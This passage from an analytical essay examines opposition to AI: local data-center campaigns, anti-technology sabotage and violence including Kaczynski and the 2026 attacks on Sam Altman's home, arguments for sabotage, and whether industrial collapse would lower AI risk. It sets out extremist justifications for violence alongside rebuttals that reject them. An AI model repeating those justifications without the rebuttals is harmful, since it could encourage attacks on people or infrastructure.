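Most opponents of data centers aren't trying to stop AI. Data Center Watch found that they usually object to higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values or the loss of green space. Some also object to who bears the harm. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight, and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that fight. These are good reasons to oppose a data center even if AI poses no existential risk, but a developer can often settle such complaints without training a smaller model.

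Many of the new rules let developers build if they meet conditions that have no effect on how dangerous their AI models are. One Kansas measure bans data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, so a company could comply by cooling its chips with less water. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants a moratorium only until data centers use union labor, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy. In St. Louis, a developer won the city's support with about $15 million in community benefits, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*.

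If residents get what they want, AI's growth could become easier. A company that pays for its own power lines gives neighbors less reason to object to its next project. Clear rules also reduce the chance that a council will reject a project after the developer has spent years on it. Someone who fears extinction from AI and joins a campaign over water for that reason will probably lose most of their allies once the company fixes the water problem.

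Size caps come closer to restricting frontier AI, because the largest training runs need very large data centers. Several Ohio communities set the cap at 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data center but rules out a giant campus. OpenAI and Anthropic have been seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts as their larger ones run late, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Small, scattered sites are better suited to answering users' questions than to training one very large model, so a widespread cap might hinder training more than everyday use.

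People who want limits on AI can reply that a delay gives researchers and governments more time, whatever the residents' motives. But two weeks is too short to matter much. Higher costs could have a larger effect. From January, Virginia will require data centers to commit to 14-year power contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Rystad thinks such terms will outlast the moratoria, but expects them to mostly affect speculative projects. The richest companies, which build frontier AI, can afford these terms.

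Delay costs a developer most once the chips have arrived. Nieboer's firm estimates that leaving a finished data center idle for a year costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt, compared with less than $1 million for a delay before construction begins. But opponents have the most legal power before a developer has secured its approvals. They can usually stop a project at that stage, when doing so costs the company little, but vested rights protect the building by the time delay would be expensive.

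The campaigns' most valuable effect may be political attention. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The number of state bills on data centers and other large users of electricity rose from 57 in 2024 to 445 in 2026. Investors also noticed, which they hardly did during the ChatGPT boycott. Shares in the data center company CoreWeave fell by almost 19 percent within days of the election.

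This attention is less certain to lead to limits on AI itself. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it can't distinguish voters worried about losing control of AI from those worried about electricity bills. A politician can satisfy the second group by making technology companies pay for the grid. People who want limits on dangerous AI would still have to persuade that politician to do more, but the politician would already have learned that voters will support restrictions on the industry.

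## What have sabotage and violence achieved?

Kaczynski's bombs won him readers, but they didn't measurably slow any technology. In 1984, six years into his campaign, about 8 percent of American households had a computer, according to the Census Bureau. By 1997, the year after his arrest, about 37 percent did. The three people he killed were a computer-store owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, and none of them was building the intelligent machines he wrote about. David Gelernter, the computer scientist he maimed, stayed at Yale and kept writing about computers.

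Kaczynski still has readers. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, says Kaczynski is more popular now than during the bombings. He told an event in Washington that young people who don't know how the crimes affected people routinely share quotations from him, The National reports. But the threat that got the manifesto printed also led to Kaczynski's arrest, and his readers haven't necessarily become followers. Kurzweil and Joy, who did most to spread his passage on machines within the technology industry, both rejected his conclusion.

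### Sabotage after Kaczynski

The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of environmental saboteurs, did far more damage to property. The FBI estimated in 2002 that it and the allied Animal Liberation Front had committed more than 600 crimes in the United States since 1996, at a cost of over $43 million. The most expensive was a fire at a Colorado ski resort in 1998. The resort rebuilt, and in January 2000 it opened the expansion that the arsonists had tried to stop. The network also opposed genetic engineering, but the share of American soybean acreage planted with modified varieties rose from 17 percent in 1997 to 87 percent in 2005. Federal agents eventually broke up the network's most active cell, and judges sentenced members to up to 13 years in prison.

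A group called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began attacking scientists in Mexico in 2011. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) attributes the killing of a nanotechnology scientist that year to the group, and says the group claimed 48 attacks across Latin America before its activity declined. Italy's Polizia di Stato, which arrested an alleged member in Turin, counts over 100 attacks, with seven people dead and 12 injured. The totals may differ because the police include attacks by people in other countries who used the group's name. Nobody has shown that the attacks slowed nanotechnology, which laboratories around the world were developing at the same time.

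Sabotage and intimidation can delay a single project. In 2004 a campaign against animal experiments halted construction of a laboratory at Oxford University for about 16 months. The campaign included lawful protest as well as threats and arson. The university obtained court injunctions against the protesters, Parliament passed a law to protect animal research, and the laboratory opened in 2008. In 2024 an attack by German anarchists stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days. Lubrano reports that Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. Two months after the attack, the local council approved a plan to expand the factory.

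### The cases of 2026

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home on April 10 and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. A gate caught fire, and security staff put out the fire, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Authorities say his writings warned of humanity's "impending extinction".

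Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and carry 19 years to life in prison, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. No court had tried him by July 8, when a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports.

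Altman responded to the attack by publishing a photograph of his husband and son and writing that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He had been warning about AI for years while building it, so this was hardly a concession to the attacker. There is no sign that the attack delayed any of OpenAI's models.

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that the police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and gave no motive, so the note is the main public evidence of one. The police did not publicly identify a suspect in the days that followed. The city had already approved rezoning for the data center Gibson supported, and he said the shooting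 would not deter him, according to IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot*.

In the Italian case, police arrested a 25-year-old political science student in Rome on April 3, before any attack. Investigators allege that he used Instagram to publish instructions for making weapons and to urge attacks modeled on Kaczynski's. He is charged with training for terrorism and glorifying it, according to Sky TG24's *Pianificava azioni terroristiche ispirate a Unabomber, arrestato* (2026). A judge ordered him held in custody, which isn't a finding of guilt. Lubrano reports that he had over 200,000 followers, while RTL 102.5's *Arrestato a Teramo anarchico che ispirandosi a Unabomber dava isruzioni su instagram* (2026) puts the number at about 20,000.

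In September, vandals in Montreal damaged the offices of Mila, an AI research institute, and of a nearby AI company. Police said about 10 people had smashed windows and left graffiti, which is less than the title of Wilkins (2026), *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, suggests. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, leads the *Safety Report* and is among the best-known scientists calling for caution about AI, so he shares at least some of the vandals' fears.

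The year's deadliest attack with any link to AI was motivated mainly by hatred of Muslims. In May, two self-described ecofascists carried out a fatal attack on a San Diego mosque, and their manifesto complained about AI-generated junk along with much else, according to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*. Counting the attack as violence against AI would exaggerate that trend and obscure the attackers' main motive.

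### Who turns to violence, and how governments respond

Lubrano sees these events as the work of anarchists, eco-extremists, eco-fascists and people with no clear ideology who separately settled on similar targets, not as a coordinated campaign. Some attack people to set an example, while others attack infrastructure because the technological system depends on it. He also points out that no comprehensive database of such attacks exists. Abrams (2026) claims in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that anti-technology violence is accelerating. She may be right, but without such a database, a run of well-publicized cases can't establish that attacks are becoming more frequent.

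Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University, thinks AI can now motivate violence by itself, whereas extremists used to attach their hostility to technology to another cause, such as anarchism. Her GNET article *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and very few people who endorse violence in a survey ever commit it.

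Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada suggests that attacks arise from grievances AI produces about the economy, the power of states and institutions, and personal and social life. These grievances become more dangerous, he argues, because people harmed by AI often can't tell who is responsible (an "accountability gap") and because the technology changes faster than regulators or courts can respond (a "tempo problem"). He also blames executives who describe AI as both unstoppable and enormously disruptive, since this can persuade vulnerable people that lawful opposition is useless. His explanation is plausible, but there have been too few attacks to test it.

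Veilleux-Lepage told the Washington event that New York's pause on data centers helps narrow the accountability gap, and he rejected the idea that regulation rewards extremists. If he is right, lawful limits on AI should make violence less likely, an implication that many technology executives dislike.

All three researchers warn against treating opposition to AI as extremism. Lubrano points out that even people who want to dismantle the whole technological system may use legal or nonviolent means. He argues that treating them as terrorists would seem to confirm what extremists say about surveillance and control.

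Some authorities are already blurring the distinction. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centers as a potential threat to national security, and Wilkins writes that police have arrested scores of people who protested or defied officials at local meetings. Companies are also spending on protection. SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in 2025, twice what it spent in 2023, according to elDiarioAR. Executives have good reason to want guards, but police monitoring of data center opponents could deter residents who only want to ask about their water supply.

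### The strategic case for sabotage

The best-known recent argument for sabotage comes from the climate movement. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the scholar Andreas Malm argues that decades of peaceful protest haven't stopped companies from investing in fossil fuels. He wants activists to damage property that produces emissions, but never to harm people. He expects the damage to make such property a riskier investment and to pressure governments to act. He also argues that movements now remembered as peaceful, such as the American civil rights movement, gained from having militants alongside them.

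That last claim concerns the radical flank effect, the effect, helpful or harmful, of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines found some evidence of a helpful effect in the finances of civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. As Black militancy grew, outside donors gave more to moderate groups. Donors may have been trying to strengthen an alternative to the militants, but they may also have been responding to the major victories the moderates were winning in those years.

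In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They attributed the difference mainly to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people are willing to march or strike than to fight.

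Malm objects that supposedly nonviolent campaigns often had a violent side. In 2015, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, some of which had an armed movement alongside them. They found no overall benefit from the armed movements, and some evidence that these hurt campaigns by reducing participation. However, these studies are about violence against governments, whereas a campaign to restrict an industry needs to win over voters and legislators rather than soldiers.

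Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States is more directly about voters. In counties near nonviolent protests between 1960 and 1972, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., because rain kept people indoors and reduced unrest in some places for reasons unrelated to their politics. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. The range is wide, and the method works only if the rain had no other connection to how people voted.

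Voters don't always react that way. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which more than 50 people died, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. But both studies concern mass unrest over racial injustice, which differs greatly from a secret attack by one person or a small cell.

Two studies of activism find a helpful radical flank effect, and only one of them concerns violence. Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants who read about a radical group alongside a moderate one supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. The effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, and not from radical goals.

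Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking traffic on London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Something else could have caused part of that rise, and the protesters attacked nobody, so the result is not evidence that sabotage works.

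The experiments by Simpson's team are better evidence for Malm, but they left out much of what happens after a real attack. Participants faced no danger, saw no police response and heard nobody blame the moderates. Support for a moderate group can also rise while the movement as a whole loses sympathy. Two members of the team had earlier reported that extreme protest reduced support for the movements that used it, based on six studies with 3,399 participants.

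The effect is helpful only if the public can also tell the moderates from the radicals. In the AI debate, many people have an interest in confusing the two, as the Heartland Institute did when it put Kaczynski's face on its climate billboards. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters asked about the suspect's links to PauseAI. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), the group had to explain that he had no role in it but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum.

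### Why AI is a poor case for sabotage

Even if Malm is right about pipelines, his argument doesn't transfer well to AI. A wrecked pipeline carries no oil until someone repairs it. But much of what makes frontier AI possible is knowledge, which developers can copy at almost no cost. Copies of published research and downloadable models already exist in thousands of places, so no act of sabotage could destroy them all.

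The computing is also spread across many sites and several companies. If a developer has ten equal data centers and an attack closes one for 30 days, the developer loses a tenth of a month's computing, or three days' worth. If that developer has a fifth of the industry's compute, the industry loses about 14 hours' worth. The developer can reduce this loss by moving its most important work to the other nine sites.

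Malm's point about investors is stronger, since even a failed attack can raise the cost of insurance and guards. But the damage Tesla reported would be well under 1 percent of what AI developers plan to spend on data centers. Higher security costs would also hurt small companies more than large ones, which could leave even fewer companies developing frontier AI.

Attacking people is no more promising. Companies can replace their leaders quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it named an interim chief executive the same day. Altman returned within a week because employees and investors wanted him back, which suggests that the organization's plans weren't his alone. An attack would also probably unite employees behind their company, including worried ones who might otherwise have resigned or spoken out.

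A bigger danger is that an attack makes developers more determined and more secretive. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a covert weapons program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded that the bombing had helped cause the program. If so, displacement was above 1, because the attack increased the activity it was meant to stop. One case involving two states doesn't establish a rule, but AI companies could respond similarly by concealing more of their work, reducing outsiders' access and asking the government for protection. Independent testers, reporters and whistleblowers would then find it harder to learn what the most dangerous systems can do.

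Governments have used force against machine-breakers since the Luddites, and national security now gives them another reason to do so. Abrams notes that the U.S. Justice Department has argued that Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security. A state that sees AI developers as part of its defenses is more likely to protect them than to restrict them.

### Whether violence could be justified

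Kaczynski held that people may use any means necessary, including violence, to bring down industrial society. Ole Martin Moen argues that this view rests on highly implausible philosophical premises, although he thinks some of Kaczynski's worries about technology deserve attention. To justify his killings, Kaczynski would have to show at least that modern life is bad enough that ending it would be worth a great many deaths. Most people in industrial societies wouldn't agree that their lives are that bad.

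Someone who expects AI to kill everyone doesn't need those premises. Their argument for violence would be closer to self-defense, and most people accept that killing can be justified to prevent a murder. But self-defense requires a threat that is real and close, a response likely to stop it, and no less harmful way to do so. The attacks of 2026 stopped nothing, while lawful campaigns had by then persuaded a state to pause large data centers. The attacks also endangered a security guard and an eight-year-old boy. And anyone who claims a right to kill based on a forecast must allow the same right to people with the opposite forecast, such as someone who believes that delaying AI will deprive millions of patients of a cure.

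The main campaigns against dangerous AI reject violence. After the attack on Altman's home, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate, Newsmax reports. Some campaigners do accept force by governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that states should ban large training runs by international agreement and be willing to enforce the ban militarily. He opposes violence by individuals.

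Predictions of extinction, whether from campaigners or the companies' own executives, may still push a few unstable people toward violence. That is a reason to tell frightened people what they can lawfully do about the danger, since Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage both think violence appeals most to those who believe nobody in power will listen. The risk of violence doesn't justify hiding a danger that many experts consider real.

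## Would the collapse of industrial society prevent an AI catastrophe?

A worldwide collapse of industry would almost certainly halt frontier AI for decades or longer, because nobody could make advanced chips or run a large data center. It is the only form of refusal that would do so, since boycotts, local bans and sabotage all leave other developers free to carry on. It would also kill billions of people, and if the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry, they could face the same danger again.

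### Kaczynski's case for collapse

Kaczynski thinks a collapse could last because most modern technology depends on large organizations and disappears when they do, as the Roman aqueducts did. If this technology were lost for a generation or so, he writes in paragraph 210, rebuilding it would take centuries. An industrial society needs tools to make the tools that make its tools, so people starting from nothing would have to go through every stage again.

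The idea that collapse would prevent a catastrophe is more plausible for AI than for almost any other technology. A good blacksmith can copy a plow, but making an advanced chip takes specialized suppliers in many countries. Existing chips would eventually fail, and few people would use scarce electricity to run them while short of food.

Kaczynski is less consistent about whether people would want to rebuild. In paragraph 210 he sees no reason to believe that anyone would, because he regards enthusiasm for progress as unique to modern society. But in paragraph 165 he says the greatest danger is that industry might start up again within a few years, since many people would be anxious to get the factories running. Both claims can be true only if the desire for industry disappears once the people who remember industrial society have died.

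He also insists that the collapse must be worldwide. In paragraph 195 he takes seriously the argument that dictators could come to dominate the world if the more democratic countries fell behind in technology. He therefore wants industry to collapse everywhere at about the same time, though he admits nobody can guarantee this.

Kaczynski acknowledges in paragraph 167 that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world can't feed its population without advanced technology. He writes that even a gradual breakdown, in which the population shrank mainly through falling birth rates, would probably be chaotic and involve much suffering.

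Kaczynski dismisses the question of whether industry would eventually return. In paragraph 212 of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he writes that "there is no use in worrying about it", since nobody can predict or control events 500 or 1,000 years away. Yet in paragraph 177 he objects to industrial society partly because he expects genetic engineering to have transformed humanity "a few centuries from now". If he can use a prediction that distant as a reason to reject industrial society, he should also count industry's possible return as a reason against collapse.

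### Who wants to dismantle industry today

Lubrano argues in a 2025 article for GNET, a research network on extremism, that the violent wings of anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism share the goal of dismantling techno-industrial civilization. These movements disagree about most other things and would want very different societies afterward. Kaczynski avoided the dispute over what should follow by aiming only to destroy the existing society, and said he had no illusions about creating an ideal one.

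The best-known European movement with this goal began in France in 2022 as Anti-Tech Resistance. It draws on Kaczynski's books and has since renamed itself after one of them, *Anti-Tech Revolution*. It calls itself an above-ground movement, meaning its members work openly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the movement wants to dismantle the technological system through "legal and non-violent means". Low-tech Lab's French directory entry, *Anti-Tech Resistance*, lists talks, film debates and training in low-tech and farming skills. Members also nonviolently blockaded a cybersecurity event in Rennes in November 2024. Left-wing and environmental groups in France have accused the movement of being reactionary.

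Deep Green Resistance, an American group founded in 2011, wants people to return to a pre-agricultural level of technology. It operates openly but calls on others to use violence. Many radical environmentalists, including some who support sabotage, have denounced it, partly because it disregards the billions of people who depend on agriculture.

The French movement's rejection of violence is important and separates the movement from Kaczynski's crimes. But even if people brought about a collapse without attacking anyone, it could still cause mass starvation.

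### When a collapse would lower the risk

Whether a collapse would reduce existential risk depends on three probabilities:

- *p*, the risk of an AI catastrophe if nobody does anything to prevent it;
- *u*, the chance that civilization never recovers from the collapse;
- *q*, the risk of an AI catastrophe that a rebuilt civilization would face.

If a permanent failure to recover also counts as an existential catastrophe, then:

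total risk after a collapse = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *q*

A collapse lowers the total risk only if this is less than *p*, which means that:

*q* < (*p* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

With *p* at 20 percent and *u* at 5 percent, *q* must be below 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 percent. If a rebuilt civilization would be no safer than ours, the collapse raises the total risk from 20 to 24 percent. The table keeps *p* at 20 percent:

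| Chance of never recovering (*u*) | *q* must be below | Total risk if *q* is also 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 28.0% |
| 20% | No value is low enough | 36.0% |

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. With that estimate and *u* still at 5 percent, *q* must be below 5.3 percent, so a rebuilt civilization would have to face little more than half the risk that ours does.

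People who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone need a much smaller improvement. If *p* is 90 percent, *q* only has to be below 89.5 percent. But most of them expect disaster because nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, and a society that had lost its computer scientists would know even less about how to do it.

A collapse also can't remove risks that people have already run. If half of the 20 percent risk came before the collapse, anyone who reached the collapse safely would face a remaining risk of only 11.1 percent, and *q* would have to be below 6.4 percent. Opponents of technology couldn't choose an earlier date, since Kaczynski himself says that no revolution can break the system until its own problems have brought it into serious difficulty.

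### Would civilization recover?

The most detailed estimate of recovery comes from Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022). She asked whether the descendants of survivors reduced to hunting and gathering would rebuild industry before something else wiped them out. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and warns that parts of it are probably substantially wrong, but she published it because other researchers were already relying on it.

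Farming would probably return. People in several separate regions began to farm at roughly the same time, after the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez doubts that it took unusual luck. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because it arose only once, in Britain. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing, while others think that Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Its happening only once is weak evidence either way, because the world was already so connected that British methods spread before anyone else could have invented them independently.

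Survivors would have less easily accessible fuel than the first industrial societies did, but probably enough to industrialize again. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, and survivors could also make charcoal. They would find metal already refined, and engines to take apart and study.

Having examples of a technology to study isn't always enough to recover it. Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. But survivors of a modern collapse would also have books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions, where paper lasts, and that would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. After the first atomic test, Harvard's president asked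 his chief librarian about preserving the record of civilization. The librarian planned to microfilm 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive anyway. Kaczynski's prediction that surviving technical books would be "few and scattered" therefore looks wrong, unless people destroyed the books deliberately.

Rodriguez guessed how much each of these things would speed up or slow down a second industrialization compared with the first:

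| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the factors gives a recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. Her best guess is that industry would normally take 10,000 years to follow farming, which implies a recovery in 100 to 3,700 years, while her pessimistic guess of 90,000 years implies 1,000 to 33,000 years.

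By these guesses, surviving knowledge matters more than depleted fuel, and institutions and values matter far more than either. But she calls her figure for institutions and values very speculative. Without it, the range would fall to between about half and nine times the original speed. The collapse Kaczynski's followers hoped for might also leave fewer of those values intact than a pandemic would.

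A long recovery leaves more time for an asteroid or a supervolcano to finish humanity off. To estimate that danger, Rodriguez used a study by Ord and two colleagues. From how long the genus *Homo* has survived, they concluded that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery and extinction each have a constant chance of happening every year, then:

chance of recovering first = 1 / (1 + average recovery time × yearly chance of extinction)

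If recovery takes 30,000 years on average, which is close to the top of her pessimistic range, the chance of recovery is 1 ÷ 1.034, or about 97 percent, so *u* is 3 percent. Her most favorable estimate of the chance of recovery is 99.99 percent. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is shorter and can only rule out a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 14,000. At that much higher risk, with the same average recovery time, the chance of recovery falls to 32 percent.

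Without the bonus for institutions, the average recovery time at the pessimistic end grows to about 165,000 years, and *u* rises from 3 to 16 percent even with the lower extinction rate. If the AI risk today is 20 percent, *q* would then have to be below 5 percent.

These figures probably overstate the chance of recovery. They exclude wars and other human-made dangers, and they assume that some people survive the collapse, which Rodriguez (2020) examines separately in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She now also thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she once did, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time.

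Ord also thinks survivors would probably rebuild, but his view and hers rest partly on the same evidence. She also drew heavily on conversations with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilization, and Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophes. The people who agree that recovery is likely are few and have read one another's work, and nobody has ever observed a recovery on this scale.

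### Would a rebuilt civilization be safer?

If recovery is likely, the case for collapse depends mainly on whether people would handle AI better the second time. They might, because they could remember why some people had feared it. If scarce fuel slowed economic growth, they would also have longer to notice problems before AI became dangerous.

But the libraries that preserved warnings about AI would also preserve instructions for building it, so people could reach the dangerous stage again within a few centuries. If the books were lost, recovery would take longer, but people would reach that stage without the warnings or any of the research on making AI safe.

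Survivors of a collapse would not develop AI if they and their descendants permanently rejected technology. Rodriguez considered whether a catastrophe caused by technology might lead to such a rejection, and she thinks it very unlikely. Every group of survivors would have to reject technology, and their descendants would have to keep rejecting it for centuries, even though any group that took it up again would benefit quickly. Nobody could enforce the rejection worldwide without advanced weapons and surveillance. A rebuilt civilization could try to forbid only AI, which would demand less of people, but our civilization could try that too, and it already has the means to check whether others are complying.

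If the second civilization were no safer than the first, people who accepted the argument for collapse would have the same reason to bring it down. Civilization would have about a 60 percent chance of recovering from ten collapses if each had a 5 percent chance of being permanent. The real chance would probably be lower, because Rodriguez doubts that natural resources would last through many recoveries.

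### Whether permanent stagnation is a failure

In the calculation so far, a permanent end to industry counts as a catastrophe, as it does for Bostrom. He lists permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had, and a collapse without recovery is one way this could happen. Kaczynski considers the same outcome a success, because people would live close to nature in small communities that no large organization could control.

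This disagreement can determine whether collapse raises or lowers the risk. Suppose again that *p* and *q* are both 20 percent and *u* is 5 percent, and that people live on without industry whenever civilization fails to recover. Bostrom counts those cases as losses, so the risk rises to 24 percent. Kaczynski wouldn't count them, so the risk falls to 0.95 × 20 percent, or 19 percent. He should also hope that *u* is as large as possible, because if civilization had only a one-in-ten chance of recovering, the AI risk would fall to 2 percent.

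People disagree about whether permanently losing industry would be a catastrophe partly because they disagree about what is worth protecting, and better evidence about coal or libraries can't settle that. Bostrom cares about everything humanity might become over an enormous future. Someone who cares more about whether people are free than about what they achieve could see no tragedy in a million years of farming and fishing. But people without industry couldn't deflect an asteroid, and most of them would lose some of their children, as nearly all preindustrial peoples did. They wouldn't necessarily be free either, since Rome had slaves and medieval Europe had serfs.

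### The people who would die

The formula has a serious omission. It treats a collapse that kills billions as no loss at all, provided that civilization recovers.

Nobody knows how many people would die in a collapse of industrial society, but about 8 billion are alive today, compared with about 1 billion in 1800, before most of the world had industrialized. Researchers estimate that the food for roughly half of humanity depends on synthetic fertilizer, which is made in factories. A collapse that killed half the population would kill about 4 billion people, while a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone means 1.6 billion expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, such a collapse would cause more expected deaths than AI unless the chance of extinction from AI were above 50 percent.

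A supporter of collapse could reply that future generations count too. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* connects research on recovery to the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because only the first would prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who accepts this argument might conclude that a slightly lower chance of extinction would justify billions of deaths.

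Parfit, however, was comparing how bad two outcomes would be, not saying that anyone may cause the smaller disaster to prevent the larger one. People who give great weight to the distant future also have the most reason to fear that civilization would never recover, so they can't ignore *u* as Kaczynski does.

Most moral views would rule out the proposal even if it would lower the overall risk. The people who would starve haven't threatened anyone or agreed to die, and many have never used a chatbot. Someone who judges actions only by their results can't reject the proposal on those grounds, but has to compare collapse with other ways of reducing the risk, not only with doing nothing. If limits on AI could cut the risk from 20 to 12 percent without destroying industry, a collapse would have to leave *q* below 7.4 percent to match them, and it would still kill billions.

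One of Kaczynski's three replies to the charge that hastening a collapse would be cruel is that the system may well break down by itself, and that the longer it grows, the greater the disaster will be. The world's population has risen from under 6 billion to over 8 billion since he wrote. But suppose that a collapse today would kill 4 billion people and one in 50 years would kill 5 billion. Bringing it forward would save lives only if the later collapse is more than 80 percent likely, and even then people would lose up to 50 years of life.

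His second reply is that freedom and dignity matter more to many people than a long life. They may make that choice for themselves, but a collapse would impose it on everyone else, including children. He also says it isn't certain that keeping industry will cause less suffering than losing it. That is true, but uncertainty about future suffering is a poor reason to cause billions of nearly certain deaths.

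### If only some countries collapsed

A worldwide collapse is also much less likely than a partial one. Industry might fail in some countries while others kept their power plants, chips and laboratories. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, summarizes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's view that a country which slowed its own growth to avoid a later collapse would risk being dominated by another. A country whose industry had already failed would be even weaker.

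The effect would depend heavily on which countries collapsed. Suppose two rival groups of countries are equally likely to build dangerous AI first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful group does and 30 percent if the careless group does. The overall risk is 20 percent. If the careful group collapses, the risk rises to 30 percent because only the careless group is left.

If careful countries also tend to be open ones, a movement against technology would be more likely to weaken them than the less careful countries. The movement can meet, publish and recruit most easily in countries that allow opposition, which are also where reporters, courts and voters can put pressure on AI developers. Kaczynski's theory of self-propagating systems makes the outcome look worse, since he expects systems that pursue immediate advantage to beat those that hold back. By that reasoning, such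 systems would take over what the failed countries left behind.

A partial collapse could still slow AI by interrupting the supply of chips, which depends on companies in several countries. But the surviving governments would keep the chips they already had. They would probably also face refugees, shortages and perhaps war, and would be tempted to use AI to deal with those problems before anyone had tested it properly.

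Kaczynski saw that trying to overthrow the industrial system might leave dictators in charge of it, but he thought the risk worth taking. He considered the difference between democratic and dictatorial industrial societies small compared with the difference between either and a society without industry. He suggested that dictatorships might even be preferable because they were inefficient and more likely to break down, citing Cuba. He also named China among the dictatorships that might pull ahead, and it has since become a leading developer of AI. For anyone who mainly fears AI, a few surviving dictatorships with advanced chips and no rivals to watch them would be among the worst possible results.

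## Has any society refused one technology and kept the rest?

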